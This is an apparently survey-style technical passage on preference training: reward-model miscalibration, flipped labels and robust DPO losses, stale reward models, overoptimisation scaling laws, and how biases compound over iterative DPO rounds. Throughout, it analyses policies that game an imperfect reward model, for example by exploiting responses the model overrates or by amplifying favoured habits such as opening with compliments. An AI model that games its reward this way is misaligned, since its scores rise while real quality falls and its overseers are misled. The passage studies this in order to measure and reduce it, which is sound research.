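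Reinforcement learning maximises the score itself, so multiplying all the scores by three has the same effect on the objective as dividing $\beta$ by three, and the policy moves further from the reference model. Developers usually tune $\beta$ by trial, which can compensate for a uniform stretch but not an uneven one. If the reward model exaggerates differences in quality threefold on legal questions but not at all on recipes, the same real improvement earns three times the reward on legal questions, and no single $\beta$ suits both subjects. Some versions of GRPO divide by the spread of scores within each group, which removes the stretch but also magnifies differences between responses that are almost equally good.

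Better calibration may also help little when a policy's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, this happened in 57% of groups of eight answers, and neither reward gave the policy much usable signal in those groups.

Uneven calibration also distorts comparisons across prompts. Individual scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The score gaps between paired responses are comparable across prompts only if the reward model is equally well calibrated on each prompt. A developer who ranks all the pairs in a dataset by score gap and keeps the top tenth will therefore keep too many pairs from the subjects on which the reward model is most overconfident.

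### When miscalibration reverses a label

Unlike these distortions, a bonus that only one of two responses receives can change which one scores higher. Suppose 62% of people prefer a plainly worded answer to one that sounds very confident, which corresponds to a true lead of half a point. If the reward model adds a full point for sounding confident, the confident-sounding answer leads by half a point and becomes the chosen response.

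*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) studied this bias by scoring responses with statements of high and low confidence attached. Its recalibrated reward models gave higher scores to the low-confidence version of responses that people had rejected. For responses that people had chosen, the models' preference between the two versions was less certain than before recalibration. According to *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026), the recalibration reduced ECE while maintaining accuracy.

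Error rates also differ by subject. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices on pairs that had a clear winner. The public model agreed with people on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while the proprietary model agreed on 74% of coding pairs and 88% of mathematics pairs. The samples were small (195 coding pairs and 120 mathematics pairs), but both models show a gap of about 14 points. Rescaling the scores would not correct the 43% of coding pairs that the public model ordered wrongly.

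### What a flipped label teaches

A *flip* is a label that marks the worse response as chosen. To see what flips do to DPO, take a pair in which 90% of people prefer response A to response B. Some of the labels will name B even without any error, because one person in ten prefers it. Let $q$ be the share of labels that name A, and let $u$ be the policy's implicit reward gap in favour of A. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the average loss on such a pair as

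$$-q \log \sigma(u) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-u)$$

Its slope with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - q$. Training therefore stops pushing when $\sigma(u) = q$, that is, when

$$u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With correct labels, $q$ is 0.9 and DPO aims for log-odds of 2.20. Now flip each label at random with probability 0.2. The label names A if a vote for A survives or a vote for B flips, so $q = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the target falls to 1.05. Other flip rates give:

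| Labels flipped at random | Share of labels naming A | Log-odds DPO aims for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Randomly flipped preference labels weaken the training signal but don't change its direction, as long as fewer than 50% are flipped. A smaller $\beta$ partly compensates because it lets the policy move further for the same target.

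In iterative DPO each pair normally gets one label, so $q$ is the share of correct labels among many pairs that the policy treats alike. The effect of flipped labels therefore depends on which pairs they fall on. Suppose 20% of all labels are still wrong, now because of a length bias. The better response is shorter in a quarter of pairs, and the bias flips 80% of the labels on those pairs and none on the rest. Where the better response is longer, DPO's target is the correct 2.20. Where it is shorter, $q = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, and the target is $-1.05$. On those pairs the policy learns to write the worse response, and more labels with the same bias make it learn this more reliably.

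A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that labeling errors are hard to undo when they depend on the responses' features. The true direction of preference was known, and the chance that a label was flipped depended on those features. DPO learned a direction with an angular error of 0.591, compared with 0.153 when it was trained on correct labels. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that look unreliable, had the lowest error of the methods tested on the flipped labels, at 0.566.

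### Subtracting the expected flips

If a developer knows how often labels flip, they can adjust the loss to account for it. An early adjustment, conservative DPO, treats every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This keeps the policy from fitting any single label too closely, but it doesn't recover the original target. In the example with 20% random flips, the flips had already lowered the target to 1.05, and conservative DPO lowers it further, to 0.59.

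Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the effect of the flips instead. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on the pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with chosen and rejected swapped. The robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the swapped loss. When it is averaged over correct and flipped labels, the swapped terms cancel, leaving exactly the loss on clean labels. In the example, the target rises from 1.05 back to 2.20.

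Chowdhury and colleagues show that, with the correction, the number of pairs needed for a given quality grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 2.8 for a 20% flip rate and 25 for 40%. The factor becomes infinite at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The robust loss also has a larger gradient than DPO on every pair, including mislabeled ones, and relies on the updates from correctly labeled pairs to outweigh the others.

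Robust DPO was tested by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier's score as the gold reward. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test favoured robust DPO because the labels were flipped at a uniform rate, as the method assumes.

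A reward model's error rate varies across pairs. Even purely random scoring error flips many pairs of nearly equal quality and almost none that contrast a good response with a terrible one. When the error is systematic, robust DPO's correction can do damage. For a given $q$, robust DPO aims for the log-odds of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the length-bias example the overall flip rate is 20%, so a developer might reasonably set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. On pairs where the shorter response is better, $q$ is 0.26 and the corrected value is 0.1, so the target moves from $-1.05$ to $-2.20$, roughly doubling the log-odds in favor of the worse response. On the other pairs, $q$ is 0.9 and the corrected value is above one, which corresponds to no finite target, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart without limit.

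Chowdhury and colleagues assume $\varepsilon$ is known in their proofs but choose it by cross-validation in practice. If the validation labels come from the same biased reward model, cross-validation can't reveal the bias.

### Judging labels one pair at a time

Methods published in 2026 try to estimate how reliable each label is. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own implicit reward gap as evidence, standardised with a running mean and variance because its scale changes during training. A large positive value suggests that the label is right, a large negative value that it is flipped, and a value near zero that the pair is a tie. The method converts this value into three weights, which it uses to mix ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages any large gap. Training begins with plain DPO because an untrained policy's reward gap is not yet useful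 evidence. After that, the method applies the correction only to the extent that one of the three weights dominates.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO, and the next-best method had 55.5%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. In a smaller check on AlpacaEval 2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 56.75%, and ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs, had 56.5%.

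The method is worse at finding individual errors. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels and measured how well the flip weight separated them from the rest. It scored 0.731, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, PLC-DPO caught nearly every flipped label but also flagged 14% to 18% of the correct ones, so only 30% to 37% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

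Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weight of each pair. The derivation above gives the ideal weights. With 20% random flips, labels naming A would need 3.2 times the weight of labels naming B to bring the target back from 1.05 to 2.20. Their proof that training can find such weights relies on a second dataset with clean labels. Developers rarely have one, so the practical method uses a consistency test instead. The method translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the policy's preference between the two responses stays the same after the rewording. On summarisation and dialogue data with random flips, it outperformed several versions of DPO, most clearly at medium and high flip rates.

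Both methods take their evidence from the policy they are training, so they have difficulty detecting systematic errors. If a policy has learned a length bias from its labels, its judgments will match those labels even when someone rewords the prompt. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can fail when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. The risk is greater when the policy also supplies the labels.

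### Repeated DPO with an unreliable judge

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the effect of errors from a weak judge instead of random flips. The researchers fine-tuned a large language model on example answers written by a smaller one, many of them wrong. A classifier built from the same small model then compared pairs of responses from the larger model and picked the one it rated higher in each pair, and the larger model trained on these choices with DPO. They repeated this for several rounds on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, with small models of 2 or 7 billion parameters and larger models of 7 or 70 billion.

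After supervised fine-tuning, the larger models outperformed the supervisors whose answers they had learned from. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the policy worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle that checked responses against the correct answer, DPO improved the same starting model on the mathematics task. So the classifier's comparisons had prevented the improvement, rather than the starting policy or the DPO procedure.

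The choice of $\beta$ explains part of the failure. With oracle labels, smaller values worked better because the policy could move far enough to unlearn the mistakes in its fine-tuning data. With the classifier's labels, small values caused overoptimisation, and only a narrow range of large values gave any gain. Those large values kept the policy so close to its starting point that it retained most of its mistakes. Ye and colleagues describe the classifier's errors as systematic, arising from failures of reasoning, and doubt that methods designed for random noise would deal with them.

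The classifier's unreliable choices held back DPO, but they were still useful in *iterative label refinement*, a method Ye and colleagues propose for improving the fine-tuning data. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen. A new answer replaces the old one if the classifier prefers it, with at most 15% of the dataset replaced per round. A fresh copy of the base model then trains on the revised data. This beat DPO in all four settings, and the accuracy of the fine-tuning data rose steadily. Replacing answers without consulting the classifier made performance worse.

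A smaller study with crowdworkers gave a milder result. They had one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved quickly and then levelled off, while label refinement improved more over the two rounds. These results resembled those from the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people can compare everyday answers fairly well even in a hurry.

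The simulated judge learned from pairs containing a correct answer and a small model's attempt, but then had to choose between two attempts by a larger model. Some of its errors may come from this mismatch rather than from its size.

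## Why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes

Each round of iterative training changes the policy's outputs, so the mismatch that may have caused errors in Ye and colleagues' classifier develops even when training is set up correctly.

### Responses the reward model never saw

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. A reward model is too simple to match human judgment on every response. Fitting it to comparisons of the first policy's responses makes it as accurate as possible on responses like those and leaves larger errors on others, so the best fit for the first policy is generally not the best fit for a later one. The paper shows that even unlimited comparisons of the first policy's responses would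 lead to the wrong fit for the later policy.

The argument depends on the reward model being unable to reproduce human judgment exactly. If it could, unlimited comparisons from the first policy would be enough to train it, since a language model gives every possible response some probability. Real datasets are far too small for that. If the first policy writes a structured plan once in a million responses, a set of 100,000 comparisons will probably contain none, and the reward model will have to score such plans by extrapolating from other kinds of response.

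Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a response is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of responses from the first policy well. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs from it fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

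### Responses the reward model overrates

A reward model may score an unfamiliar response too high or too low. Training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so overrated responses that were rare at first can come to make up much of the policy's output.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 12 million parameters to pick the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", with a score of 0.23, and from 100 it picked a description of a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A larger "gold" reward model, itself only a stand-in for human judgment, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The small model had not changed, but the larger pool contained an answer that it badly overrated. From 30,000 answers the small model picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above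 the sponge.

In the heat pump example, random error alone accounts for half of the increase in score. The ideal policy under the standard objective weights each response by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score. This raises the average score by $2/\beta$, of which $1/\beta$ is quality and $1/\beta$ is error. If $\beta$ is 1, training raises the average score by two points but average quality by only one.

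In this example, overrating doesn't reduce ranking accuracy. The distribution has shifted upwards without narrowing, so the reward model still orders 75% of random pairs correctly. A developer who watched only the average score would expect twice the real improvement, but the labels for the next round would be as accurate as before.

### Responses that grow alike

Accuracy does fall if training narrows the range of scores. Suppose the policy learns to write only the kind of heat pump explanation that used to score highest out of eight. The standard deviation of its scores falls from 1.41 to about 0.86 because it no longer writes low-scoring responses. The part of quality that the score fails to capture varies as much as before, so the reward model orders only about 67% of random pairs correctly. That falls to about 63% if the policy matches the best of 100.

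This narrowing also occurs in real training runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that late in reinforcement learning, the responses to a prompt become more alike, and the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. In the heat pump example, if the spread of quality halves while the random error stays the same, accuracy on random pairs falls from 75% to 65%. If the spread falls to a quarter of its original size, accuracy falls to 58%.

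Retraining can't fully reverse this part of the decline, because the responses would also be hard for a new reward model to distinguish. To isolate the effect of staleness, a researcher has to compare the fixed reward model with an updated one on responses from the same policy.

### Measuring the decline

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, made this comparison. They used four artificial tasks in which a formula or program gives the gold reward, so they could check every label:

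- *Word Collector* gives one point for each of 30 common words that appears in a response of about 50 words.
- *Unique Nouns* counts the different nouns in a response of 50 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.
- *Contrastive Distillation* rewards text that a model with 1.3 billion parameters finds likely and one with 125 million finds unlikely.
- *Math Expressions* asks for a step-by-step solution to a random arithmetic expression and subtracts points for every edit needed to turn the policy's steps into the correct ones.

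The policy was a 125-million-parameter model, except on the arithmetic task, where it had 1.3 billion parameters.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and kept it fixed while they trained a policy with DPO. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, the reward model labelled one as chosen, and DPO updated the policy. During training, they measured on-policy accuracy, the share of pairs from the current policy, excluding ties, that the reward model ordered the same way as the gold reward. This accuracy fell over time on most tasks, especially Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points it was about 50%, which is chance level.

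The policy still benefited from the fixed reward model. Its final score on Math Expressions, where zero is perfect, was −3.5, compared with −17.1 for offline DPO trained on the same number of comparisons. On Unique Nouns, it finished with 33.2 nouns, compared with 12 for offline DPO. The reward model's labels were presumably useful early on, and the policy kept much of what it had learned from them.

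In the other experiment, the reward model started with 1,600 comparisons. Singhal and colleagues gradually added 1,000 to 4,000 new gold-labelled ones, depending on the task, as the policy changed. Between updates, the reward model labelled 16,000 to 64,000 more pairs for the policy. Its on-policy accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved, while the starting reward model generally did worse on the same policy's responses.

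This doesn't fully separate the age of the comparisons from their number, since the starting reward model had fewer of them. But the reward model with 50,000 comparisons also lost accuracy, so a large dataset didn't prevent the decline. When Singhal and colleagues gave both approaches the same total number of gold labels, policies trained with a fixed reward model performed much worse than those trained with an updated one. Part of that gap could be because the policy in the updated version also trained directly on the new gold labels.

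They repeated the comparison in a more realistic setting, with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of chatbot requests. In one version, an open reward model called Eurus supplied the gold reward. Updating improved accuracy earlier in training, but by less than on the artificial tasks. The updated version reached a higher gold reward with few labels, but results on AlpacaEval 2 showed no consistent pattern.

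The artificial tasks probably exaggerate staleness. Word Collector rewards text crammed with unrelated words, which the first policy would almost never write, so training moves the policy's outputs far from those in the original comparisons. Training a chatbot to give clearer advice changes its outputs less. The fall to 50% accuracy shows that a fixed reward model can become useless for labeling, but it is a poor predictor of how much accuracy would fall with a large chat model.

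### Evidence from larger models

Later papers use larger models but give less direct evidence, because they mainly report how good the policy became. Ackermann and colleagues tested policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They retrained the reward model during the run without collecting new labels, weighting the original comparisons towards responses the current policy would write. This raised the largest policy's win rate against reference summaries from 64.9% to 79.8%.

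Only part of such a gain comes from a more accurate reward model. In a test with a one-billion-parameter policy, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, but updating only the reference model raised it to 67.5%. The researchers also flattened the weights so much that a pair $e^{50}$ times more likely under the new policy counted at most 5% more than before, and such a small correction may not explain the rest of the gain. Training against a fixed reward model and a fixed reference model therefore left room for improvement, but these results don't show how much of the shortfall was due to staleness.

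### The scaling laws of 2022

Researchers had often seen policies get worse as their reward model scores rose, but human judgments were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

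The experiments optimized against the reward model in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, with no training. In reinforcement learning, PPO trains the policy on the scores, in most runs without a KL penalty. For both methods, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output has moved, where KL is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.2 nats for 8 responses and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

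Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured as the gain over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the reward model's own score keeps rising.

To find the peaks, set the slope to zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, which is zero at $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning it is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak:

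| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

In reinforcement learning, the peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. If $b$ falls to 0.3, it peaks at 106 nats, with a gain of 3.1.

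Gao and colleagues link $a$ to random error. In the heat pump example, where all error is random, the average quality gain under the ideal policy equals $d$, so $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. A perfect scorer would give a gain of $1.41d$. Random error slows progress but never causes a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of $b$, to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores no longer reflect quality. In their reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same across reward model sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased, so larger reward models mainly postponed the decline.

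The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Several other findings bear on how far a developer can push a fixed reward model:

- A policy of six billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model sooner.
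- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. At a given distance from the start, the gold reward was about the same with or without it, though the researchers suspected that other training settings could change this result.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar change in reward. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore not a safe number for another.

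The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what a fixed reward model costs. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of updating. Splitting the run into three stages would multiply the gain by $1 + \log 3$, or about 2.1, at the distance where the gain from a fixed reward model peaks. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it is probably too optimistic, because short stages rely on the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable. Updating would also not remove the random error that limits $a$.

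### How much more data helps

The 2022 experiments found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless and that more data helped after that, but they gave no clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the best possible gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

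where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Moving the policy much further than $\log M$ adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful distance by only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. For that model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, but linear and square-root growth in $M$ fitted much worse. The pattern also held when they drew labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of the labels.

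Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from one fixed policy. They didn't train a policy, so the reward model never had to score the new kinds of response that training can produce. Their result therefore describes how quickly extra comparisons become less useful when they all come from the same policy. Comparisons of other models' responses could be more useful.

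### DPO has the same curve for a different reason

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that offline DPO can overoptimise even though it never uses a reward model to score new responses. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, and the smallest model overoptimised soonest. With weak KL regularisation, most policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

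The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The best-of-$n$ formula, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data are stronger evidence that the curve has a peak than that either formula is correct.

This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses have changed relative to each other. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a dataset that contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, a policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%. Training can therefore move almost all the probability to C, which nobody has judged.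 In a small simulated task, all three losses moved probability to responses outside the data.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, closer to overfitting a dataset than to exploiting a reward model. It may be easier to reduce. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a reweighted version of DPO stayed much closer to the reference model under weak regularisation, and its summarisation performance, scored by a gold reward model, did not decline.

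Iterative DPO can have both problems, but it can correct the one that Rafailov and colleagues describe. If one round moves the policy towards C, the policy will generate C in the next round and the reward model will score it. A low score makes C a rejected response. But if the reward model was not trained on anything like C and scores it too highly, the next round reinforces the mistake. Fresh sampling therefore makes the policy less dependent on a fixed set of pairs but more dependent on the reward model's accuracy on new responses.

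### When a fixed reward model is good enough

A policy can improve during a short training run with a fixed reward model. Dong et al. and Lanchantin et al. both improved their policies without updating the reward model. Their reward models stayed accurate enough for the policies to keep improving, though they may have become less accurate during training.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares the average reward with the policy's true accuracy over a run of 100 steps. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to earn more reward than its accuracy justified. Responses grew longer, but the reward did not rise with their length. This was a favourable case because each question had a definite answer, whereas there are many more ways to make an essay look better than it is.

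The reward model's accuracy depends more on how far the policy moves than on the number of rounds. Three rounds with a small $\beta$ can move the policy further than ten with a large one. But Ye and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ also limits improvement.

Training the reward model on responses from many models, including some better than the current policy, should let the policy move further before the reward model becomes unreliable. Policy training can then move the policy towards responses like those in the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues' argument implies that more comparisons of the first policy's responses are a poor substitute for this broader data.

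A developer can check whether a fixed reward model is still accurate enough by having people compare a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy and measuring how often the model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a fall to 65% would be easy to detect. If accuracy has fallen, the developer can train a second reward model on some of the new comparisons and test both models on the rest to find out whether the old one is stale or the responses have become harder to tell apart.

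## How labelling errors carry over from one round to the next

A developer who finds that a reward model has become inaccurate can replace it, but by then the policy has already trained on its labels. How much of the damage lasts depends on what each round takes over from the one before. An error can carry over through:

- the policy's weights, if each round continues training the model that the last round produced
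- the reference model, if the developer resets it to the latest policy
- the policy's outputs, if the developer saves them as training data for later models
- the judge, if the same weights both write the responses and label them.

### The policy's weights

The ideal solution to the DPO loss for a given set of pairs depends on the labels, the reference model and $\beta$, but not on the weights at the start of the round. If every round reached that solution, the starting weights would matter only because they determine which responses the policy samples. In practice, a round usually makes only one or two passes over its pairs, so the policy also keeps earlier behaviour that the new pairs do little to change.

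A habit learned from a faulty reward model can be hard to remove after the reward model is corrected, because the policy rarely samples answers without it. Suppose the faulty model favoured answers that open with a compliment, and 98% of the policy's answers now do. To unlearn the habit under a corrected reward model, the policy needs pairs in which only one answer opens with a compliment. If the habit is equally common on every prompt and the policy writes eight answers to each, all eight will open with a compliment on 85% of prompts, and no labels on those answers can discourage the habit.

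Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. In the DPO experiments, they gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then trained it for several cycles. The chosen responses always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users preferred every new version to the original. The labels therefore favoured the trait in every cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

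The trait usually grew when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, and in some runs it became extreme. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly eliminated this growth. The trait then grew only when the learning rate was constant and each cycle used a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

Roe and colleagues used the model that began each cycle as that cycle's reference, so restarting from the initial weights also restored the initial reference. The experiment therefore shows that a restart can stop a trait from growing, but not whether the trait had persisted through the weights or the reference.

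### A reference model that moves with the policy

With $\pi_0$ as both the starting policy and the reference, the ideal policy after the first round is, up to rescaling,

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$$

If the developer keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference and uses the same reward model again, the second round has the same target as the first. If the developer resets the reference to $\pi_1$, the second round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again:

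$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

After $T$ rounds the result is

$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{r/(\beta/T)}$$

This is the policy that a single round would produce with $\beta$ divided by $T$, the number of rounds. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.02$, which constrains the policy much less than the value the developer chose.

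The multiplication applies to errors as well as to quality. Suppose the reward model gives a small bonus $b$ to responses with some feature, even though they are no better or worse than the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a bonus of 0.07 points doubles them. A bonus that small is hard to notice, because it changes the predicted preference between two equally good responses from 50% to only 51.7%. If 2% of the first policy's responses have the feature, resetting the reference each round raises that share to about 40% after five rounds.

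A developer can also choose something in between. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse reference models that average the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and of a fixed base model, with weight $1-\alpha$. When the base model is the starting policy, a share $\alpha$ of the accumulated change passes into each new reference, so the total approaches the equivalent of $1/(1-\alpha)$ rounds and goes no further. For the feature whose odds double, the share of responses that have it is:

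| Rounds | Reference fixed | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | Reference reset every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 26% | 40% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% | 65% | 95% |

Chen and colleagues prove that with a full reset, the policy eventually puts all its probability on one response, provided that people's preferences rank the responses consistently and are stronger between responses further apart in the ranking. Their proof is for a method closely related to DPO, and they derive similar results for DPO itself. They also ran the update formula for 3,000 iterations on small preference tables built from human ratings, without training a language model, and the policies became more concentrated as $\alpha$ rose. The preferences in both the proofs and these runs contained no errors, so a perfect reward model would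 not prevent the loss of variety.

Random errors build up more slowly than systematic ones if they differ from round to round. With a full reset, the policy's log-probabilities change by the sum of the scores from all rounds, divided by $\beta$. After nine rounds, true quality has counted nine times, and so has any constant bias. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only three times that of a single round's error. A frozen reward model's errors don't cancel, because it gives the same response the same wrong score every round.

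Resetting the reference also preserves the effects of mistakes that a developer has since corrected. If four rounds include the bonus and the fifth uses an unbiased reward model, the ideal policy for the fifth round still has the feature in 25% of its responses. With a fixed reference, that figure would return to 2%.

The KL divergence from each round's own reference can understate this accumulation. In the heat pump example with random scoring error, one ideal round moves the policy $1/\beta^2$ nats from its reference. Three rounds, with the reference reset after each, move it $9/\beta^2$ nats from the starting policy, because the shift in scores triples and the divergence grows with the square of that shift. A developer who logs 10 nats in each round might assume a total of 30, when the policy is 90 nats from where it began.

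In practice, DPO follows this arithmetic only loosely, because it trains on hard labels instead of exact scores and stops before reaching the ideal policy. DPO also has few pairs from which to learn about a rare feature. When 2% of responses have the feature, about 4% of random pairs contain one response with it and one without. That share rises to nearly half when 40% of responses have the feature. A small bias may therefore spread slowly at first and speed up once the feature is common.

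*TPMM-DPO* gives round-by-round results for DPO with a reset reference. The experiments trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on conversations about being helpful. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the policy's responses, and the experimenters then flipped some of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the responses of the model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement:

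| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

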